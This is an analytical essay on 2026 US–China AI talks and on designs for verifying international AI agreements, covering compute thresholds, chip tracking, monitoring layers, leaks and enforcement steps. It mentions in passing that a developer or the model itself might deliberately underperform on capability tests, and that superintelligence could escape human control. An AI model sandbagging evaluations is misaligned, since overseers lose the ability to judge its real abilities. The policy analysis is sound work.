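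The main American accusation concerned *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. Before the May summit, a White House memo had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). On 8 September, three government agencies, including the NSA, named six companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and said the Chinese government probably knew what they were doing. China called the accusation groundless and accused the United States of trying to build a monopoly, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

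Twelve days after that accusation, Bessent proposed the alert system. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted the advanced chips that Chinese customers can buy or rent in foreign data centres. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned over a relationship with a woman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China called the suspicion a smear. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). Bessent said the spying allegations did not come up when the presidents met.

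The distrust did not stop the two sides from meeting, but it probably limited what they could share. Exchanging methods for testing a model reveals little. Letting the other side's experts use an unreleased model would be a much better check on its safety, but it would also let them collect the model's answers, which the United States accuses Chinese companies of doing. Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off would predict an agreement like this one, with talks and warnings but no access to unreleased models.

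American officials also disagreed about what the talks were for. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the embassy in Beijing, told an audience in July that dialogue gave the United States "visibility" into Chinese AI. She asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploiting them. Chow quotes this as an argument for the talks, though a Chinese official could read it as a reason to refuse them.

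### Did the revelations cause the talks?

The timing fits the idea that Mythos pushed the two governments toward talks. The first announcement of a dialogue came five weeks after the model, and Chow reports that officials in both countries had grown more worried in between. Bessent is the most direct link between the two events. He called in the bankers over Mythos in April, and in May he described on television a protocol to keep such models from criminals and terrorists, the danger Mythos had drawn attention to.

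But Bessent was also the chief American negotiator on trade with China, so he might well have led the AI talks anyway. The White House summary and the reported parts of his November speech give general reasons, such as shared risks and misunderstanding, and do not single out a model or an incident.

Much of the US–China diplomacy on AI was under way before the Mythos announcement. American and Chinese officials held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden, but no second round followed. Xi listed AI among possible areas of cooperation when he met Trump in South Korea in October 2025. Trump had agreed to visit Beijing months before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of Mythos, and then postponed the trip because of the war with Iran. Trump and Xi would have met in May without Mythos, and they would probably have said something about AI.

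Trade explains the timing of the talks better than any revelation does. In September the most pressing item was a tariff truce due to expire on 10 November, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), and the United States also wanted more Chinese rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. The summit extended the truce to 10 January 2027. If AI had been part of the bargaining, one would expect one side to have traded it for something, but no such exchange is public. Bessent also kept looser chip controls, the most valuable AI concession, out of the alert proposal.

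Summit diplomacy is a stronger rival explanation. Trump and Xi planned four meetings in 2026, and each needed something to announce. A channel without rules commits neither side to much, and it was one of several similar results. ABC News reported that the same summit produced a promise to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, which can be explained without Mythos. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the whole package as an attempt to make the relationship less dependent on the two leaders personally.

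Public pressure probably mattered less. Bessent made his proposal eight days after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September calling for slower AI development, but Reuters had already reported plans for the dialogue in July (Asia Times, 2026). Trump responded to such calls by saying that regulation would help China overtake the United States, and Beijing condemned the essay as fearmongering because Amodei also wanted to keep the limits on chip sales.

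Each side explained the talks in a way that flattered itself. Bessent said that China agreed to talk because it was behind. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing, particularly after China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Both accounts were aimed at domestic audiences, and neither included evidence of what the other side was thinking.

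On this evidence, the revelations may well have helped shape the agenda of the meetings, though they probably did not bring the meetings about. The Geneva round of 2024 produced no warning system, and by September 2026 officials could point to a swarm of agents that had attacked a company. An internal document showing when American officials first proposed the channel, and what they cited, would largely settle the question. Without one, the argument for the revelations' influence rests on timing and on one official's overlapping jobs.

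The agreement's content is another reason for caution. Bessent described a channel for serious incidents involving a country's models, and the Mythos announcement was not an incident. If an American company finished a similar model, the public terms would not require Washington to warn Beijing before the news came out.

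## How AI verification could withstand a revelation

In late November 2026 the United States and China were still working on their AI dialogue and incident channel, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). Neither the dialogue nor the channel lets one country check the other's work on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Researchers have designed much of what such checks would need, and the earlier cases suggest how those designs might fail when a secret comes out.

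### What an agreement would have to check

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, uses a deliberately demanding example in which the United States and China agree to declare in advance every training run that uses more than a set amount of compute (the number of calculations the chips perform). The agreement provides warning but does not limit what either side may build. National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and the operators of large data centres to keep records that show any tampering. A secretariat run by both governments would compare these records with inventories of chips, and could ask to visit a site if the figures did not match.

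Compute is easier to count than algorithms or training data, which take up little space and are easy to hide. A large training run takes thousands of specialised chips, usually for months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the American research organisation RAND, divides the checking into four tasks. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared runs happened as described, that the resulting models meet any agreed rules, that known data centres did no other large runs, and that nobody has a large hidden stock of chips. An agreement that only required runs to be declared would make the second task mostly unnecessary. A state that wanted to cheat would choose the method inspectors were least likely to notice, so the system is only about as good as its weakest check.

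Hidden chips may be the weakest point. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on a single analysis for its claim that investigators could detect a secret site with the power of 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip. It adds that nobody has established how small a site they could find, or studied deliberate concealment enough. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ calculations, the level at which an American executive order of 2023, since revoked, made companies report their training runs. If each chip manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 10,000 of them would need

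10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds

or about 290 days. A state with a site slightly too small to find could therefore break the agreement in less than a year, and several such sites working together would be faster.

This is one reason *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips. But millions of AI chips were already in use at the time, and no central body had tracked them.

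The threshold would also need regular revision, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, and a reasoning model can become more capable without new training by calculating for longer when someone uses it.

### The proposals and their readiness

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, three that depend on equipment and three that depend on people. Each could in principle be sufficient on its own. The times in the table are Scher and Thiergart's estimates for the same or closely related methods.

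| Layer | How it works | What else it could reveal | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip signs a log of what it ran | Code, data and the model itself, if the protection fails | At least 2 years, plus time to replace old chips |
| Network taps | Devices sample the traffic between chips | Parts of the model and its training data | 2–5 years |
| Power meters and other sensors | Monitors compare energy use with declared work and repeat samples of it | When a laboratory is busy and how well it uses its chips | 1–5 years |
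| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Anything else the employee knows | Under 1 year |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff on agreed subjects | Who the key people are, and what they let slip | Under 1 year |
| National intelligence | Spies, satellites and intercepted messages | Anything it happens to find | Already in use |

The equipment layers could provide the most detail but are the least ready. AI chips now include a feature called confidential computing, which is supposed to let two parties run an agreed program on their secret data without seeing each other's. Its defences have a poor record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this and related technology. Devices outside the chip are easier to make secure, but inspectors might need millions of them, one for every chip. One per rack of servers could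 be enough if inspectors could tolerate larger errors.

Scher and Thiergart focus more on what governments could do at short notice, and conclude that physical access can often make up for immature technology. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras within a year. Operators could also split a data centre into groups of about 128 chips and slow the connections between groups. Each group could still answer users' text questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could check this without reading any code, so the check would reveal little. However, the split would hamper models that handle images and video, and better methods of training across slow connections could defeat it.

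Progress since then has been uneven. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe methods that governments could put in place in about a year to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They think the same methods could help monitor future agreements. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) tackles the harder problem of recording everything that enters and leaves a group of AI chips when the two sides have no processor that both trust.

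In November 2026, a group of Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), which distinguishes verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure and treats the three as complementary. The methods above fit roughly into these categories. Oversight would include inspections and interviews, which reveal whatever the inspectors see and hear. Proof would include a signed record or a repeated calculation, which can in principle reveal little beyond the answer. Infrastructure would include the chips, taps and sensors, and the risk is what they could record if someone had tampered with them. The researchers say that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing, and they ask how the two countries could develop them in a way that both trust.

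### How better monitoring could shrink access

Daley argues that improving one part of AI verification can make another worse. Suppose the inspected state sends only a short report on each group of chips, saying how many were working and when some failed. A rival could combine these reports with satellite pictures, electricity use, job advertisements and research papers to estimate when a laboratory will finish its next model. The inspected state expects this, so it sends less. The monitor then becomes less sure that nobody is cheating, and opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand stricter checks, which need more access and so make the inspected state more afraid of spying. Better AI speeds up the cycle because it makes every record more revealing, including records the monitor stored years ago.

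Even yes-or-no answers could leak secrets if there were enough of them. Baker and colleagues suggest that a test could report only whether a state complied, which is one bit of information. A monitor that asked 1,000 such questions a day would receive 365,000 bits in a year, or about 45 kilobytes. Baker and colleagues warn that kilobytes of output could leak an algorithm or a little training data, though leaking a large model would take terabytes. Honest answers would nearly all be "yes" and so would carry far less information, but a rigged device could use the full 45 kilobytes.

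Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy. The verification channel would separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state could check what the channel had collected, kept and passed on. Specialists would test in advance how much information leaked when a monitor asked the same question repeatedly or combined the answers with other data. The X-ray scanner in the INF treaty was a simple version of this. For AI, Daley cites an experiment that reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but concedes that nobody has shown it would work against a determined state.

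A commentary in Lawfare is more optimistic, noting that cryptography already lets one party run an agreed program on private data and prove the result to another party without revealing anything else. If this worked for AI on a large scale, it would remove much of the danger inside the verification channel. It would not limit what a rival can infer from satellites and spies, and governments would still have to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

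That last judgement is political. During the test-ban talks, experts knew that a state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the work. Daley expects the same argument over hidden training runs, and suggests that a panel trusted by both sides should test the likely ways of cheating before negotiators commit themselves. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that research on verification can also guide evaders, so the panel could publish its conclusions and keep its methods secret.

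Daley does not estimate how strong the cycle is, and it does not always run in one direction. In the INF talks, the United States dropped its own demand for "anytime, anywhere" inspections.

### Why independence matters more than numbers

Suppose each of the six layers has a 30 percent chance of catching a particular violation, and that they work independently. Each then has a 70 percent chance of missing it, so *n* working layers catch it with probability

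1 − 0.7ⁿ

| Situation | Working layers | Chance of catching the violation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has gone wrong | 6 | 88% |
| A revelation discredits two layers | 4 | 76% |
| Four layers share a compromised supplier | 2 | 51% |

Adding one layer of equipment from a different supplier protects better against a compromised supplier than adding two layers from the same one. The two layers raise the chance of detection on paper to 94 percent, compared with 92 percent for the single layer. But if the original supplier turns out to be compromised, the chance falls to 51 percent with the two added layers and 66 percent with the single one. A state that had rigged the equipment would know when to cheat, so deterring it depends on the chance of detection after the supplier is compromised.

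The percentages are illustrative because nobody has measured them, but they can show how revelations combine. In the worked example of Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal needed monitors to catch 31 percent of attempts, or about 56 percent after one side learned that its rival could build weapons faster than expected. A monitoring system reduced to 51 percent would be good enough in the first case but not the second. The deal could therefore survive either a failure of monitoring or a surprise about the rival's abilities, but collapse if both happened.

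The calculation also assumes that every layer covers every way of cheating. If two of the six work only inside declared data centres, a state with a secret site faces four layers from the start.

Layers can share weaknesses less obvious than a common supplier. Whistleblowers, interviews and human spies all depend on somebody talking, so a state can weaken all three at once by giving the work to a few loyal, closely watched people. Secrecy is hard for a project as large as GPT-4, for which OpenAI listed 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft staff. But Baker and colleagues note that automation could reduce the number of people a project needs. Layers that rely on equipment may likewise all send their data to the same computers for analysis.

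Another shared weakness is dependence on the inspected state's consent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by the access they need, from satellites and others that need little or no access to inspections that a state has to approve. If inspectors leave after a dispute, as they did in Iraq and Iran, only the methods that need no permission are certain to continue.

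### An undeclared training run comes to light

If one government learned that a company in the other country was training a large undeclared model, it would have uncovered a hidden programme like Iraq's. How it was found would matter a great deal. If a spy discovered a run that the sensors had missed, both governments would have to lower their estimate of what the sensors could catch everywhere.

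An AI agreement between two powers would be closer to the Soviet biological case than to Iraq, because tighter inspections would require the consent of the state that cheated. Writing the extra powers into the original text would be much easier than negotiating them during a scandal. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) draws a similar lesson from the history of nuclear treaties, recommending an incomplete system built early, with the legal authority and precedents to close gaps quickly when governments want to.

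Verification needs to be fast because a finished model is easy to copy. Daley writes that a system that finds a training run only after the model is finished "provides information, not a warning". A right to challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites, would help only if governments used it more readily than the IAEA's special inspections. An annual quota of short-notice visits, such as the 18 that New START allowed, would make them routine.

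The two sides would also need to agree in advance what happens next. *How to Catch a GPU* stops at detection and leaves the response open. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of steps:

1. Ask for an explanation.
2. Investigate the particular company or site.
3. Allow more intrusive checks than usual, such as letting inspectors read code.
4. In an extreme case, demand that some or all of the state's AI data centres shut down during the investigation.
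5. Apply part of a penalty, so that a series of ambiguous violations does not go unpunished.

Asking a question first reduces the harm from false alarms. A shutdown of data centres would be easy to check from their power supply, but it would be very expensive because hospitals and banks may depend on the same chips. Daley would add penalties such as the loss of market access. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, likewise argues that shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could work without trust.

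A company that violates an AI agreement may have acted without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues propose using reporting as evidence of whether the government was involved, since a government is likely to notice a violation on its territory before foreign inspectors do. If the government reports the violation itself, it was probably not involved. An agreement could reward such reporting by treating a prompt report as compliance.

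An employee might be the first to speak up. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, lists whistleblower protection among the main verification tools and says that companies' own reports cannot replace outside checks. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees confidentially see what their employer has declared about their work and meet inspectors regularly in person. Scher and Thiergart propose offering whistleblowers asylum. If a rival power grants it, the home government will probably call the whistleblower a spy, as the Soviet Union could have called Pasechnik. Asylum in a third country would make that charge less convincing, though it would not protect relatives who stayed behind.

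### A monitoring device leaks

In the second case, engineers find that a network tap in a data centre has been sending information to the other side. The closest precedent is the reported American spying through UNSCOM. Even honest inspectors would come under suspicion, and the inspected state may well want all the equipment removed.

The best protection is to build the verification devices jointly. Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use one simple, published design, watch the devices being made, scan them on arrival and take a random sample apart. If both countries use the same device, each government has a reason to want it secure. That incentive has limits, because the NSA is suspected of putting a backdoor in the Dual EC standard even though American companies also used it.

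It is therefore safer to assume that a device may have hidden functions and give it nowhere to send what it collects. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the taps only record. The inspected state commits itself to the records in advance, and a random sample is checked in rooms with no outside connection. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a related scheme, with simple single-purpose hardware in ordinary data centres and one special data centre that both sides have verified. Baker and colleagues would have the monitoring state supply and run the computers in such a facility, while the inspected state guarded the building and limited what left it.

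Even good equipment will sometimes fail, so the agreement should specify interim replacements to avoid a monitoring gap like the one at Karaj in Iran. Scher and Thiergart generally propose more physical access where technology is missing, but a government that has just found a spying device will want to give less. Power meters from a different supplier, or slower connections between groups of chips, would be easier to accept because they reveal little. Leaked data cannot be recovered, but a strict limit on how long monitors may keep records would reduce the damage.

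A state could also invent a leak to escape monitoring, and outsiders might find the claim as hard to check as China's accusation against Nvidia's H20 chip. An agreement could let a state disconnect a suspect device at once, as long as it gave the device within a few days to a laboratory both sides had chosen beforehand.

### A company announces an unexpected ability

The third case resembles the Mythos announcement. No government has cheated and the monitoring has worked, but one side suddenly looks more capable than the other had believed. In Coe and Vaynman's model, that alone can end a deal.

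A duty to declare large training runs would reduce the surprise, since the rival would have known for months that a big model was coming. But it would not have known what the model could do, and the developer itself may not know before testing it. The new ability might also come from additional training below the threshold for declaration.

A separate duty to give notice could fill this gap. When a model passed an agreed level on a test, for instance by breaking into a simulated company network, its developer would tell its own government, which would inform the other government before any public announcement. The incident channel's public terms do not require this. The notice could contain test results and fixes for widely used software, without giving access to the model. Foreign hackers would still learn from it which company to attack, so the developer would need to secure the model first.

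The other side would also have to believe the results. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong objects that the assessment of Mythos relied mainly on American standards for an American product, and that outsiders could not easily tell whether the developer had judged its own model. Foreign delegates made a similar complaint about the NSA's ciphers. Jointly written tests would be a reasonable answer to Dong's objections, and confidential computing could then show that the tested model was the one in use. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential evaluations of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy technology.

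Even a secure test can understate a model's abilities. Scher and Thiergart warn that a developer, or the model itself, might deliberately do badly. A notice should therefore also trigger a review of the threshold and the monitoring, in case the new ability has made both too weak.

### Why the leader may refuse

None of these provisions helps if one side does not want an agreement. Daley's example assumes that neither country expects a small lead to become permanent. If the first country to reach some level of AI could stay ahead for good, advance warning would mainly help the country that was behind, and the leader would have no reason to provide it. Scher and Thiergart partly agree, writing that the United States might not need international cooperation, at least in the short term, if export controls and strong security preserved its lead.

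Politicians in the leading country give a simpler reason for reluctance. When asked whether the United States would pause AI development if it became too dangerous, Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* uses the remark to argue for better verification, which would address that doubt but would not persuade a government that had decided to win whatever China did. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, expects countries to make the most important decisions on their own, out of national and political self-interest, but still sees value in talks that show each side the other's safety practices.

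The history of arms control is only a partial guide to AI verification. The Soviet Union disliked the missile freeze proposed in 1964 because it was the weaker side and the freeze would have kept it behind. A duty to declare training runs does not keep any country ahead or behind, so the weaker side has less reason to object than it would to a freeze, and the leader has more.

The leading country might accept monitoring in exchange for something else. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how chips are used could replace some of the broad American export bans, which would give China more chips and American companies more sales. In December 2026, however, Congress was moving in the opposite direction. The checks closest to being ready for use are also one-sided, since Avellar and Grunewald's methods apply to chips that the United States sells to others. *How to Catch a GPU*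 explicitly leaves out how the two powers would verify each other at home. The United States has yet to show that it would accept on its own territory the checks it asks of buyers in countries such as Malaysia.

Advocates of the strictest agreements reject the idea that winning the AI race is worth anything. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous AI research. They fear that superintelligence could escape human control and destroy humanity. A leader who shared this fear would see nothing to gain from building superintelligence first, but one who thought the risk was small would see the proposal as giving up an advantage.

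A frightening event could change that judgement quickly. Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 both led to fast cooperation, even between rivals. After such an event, governments would have to work with the tools available at the time, which at present are mainly inspectors, cameras, whistleblowers and spies.
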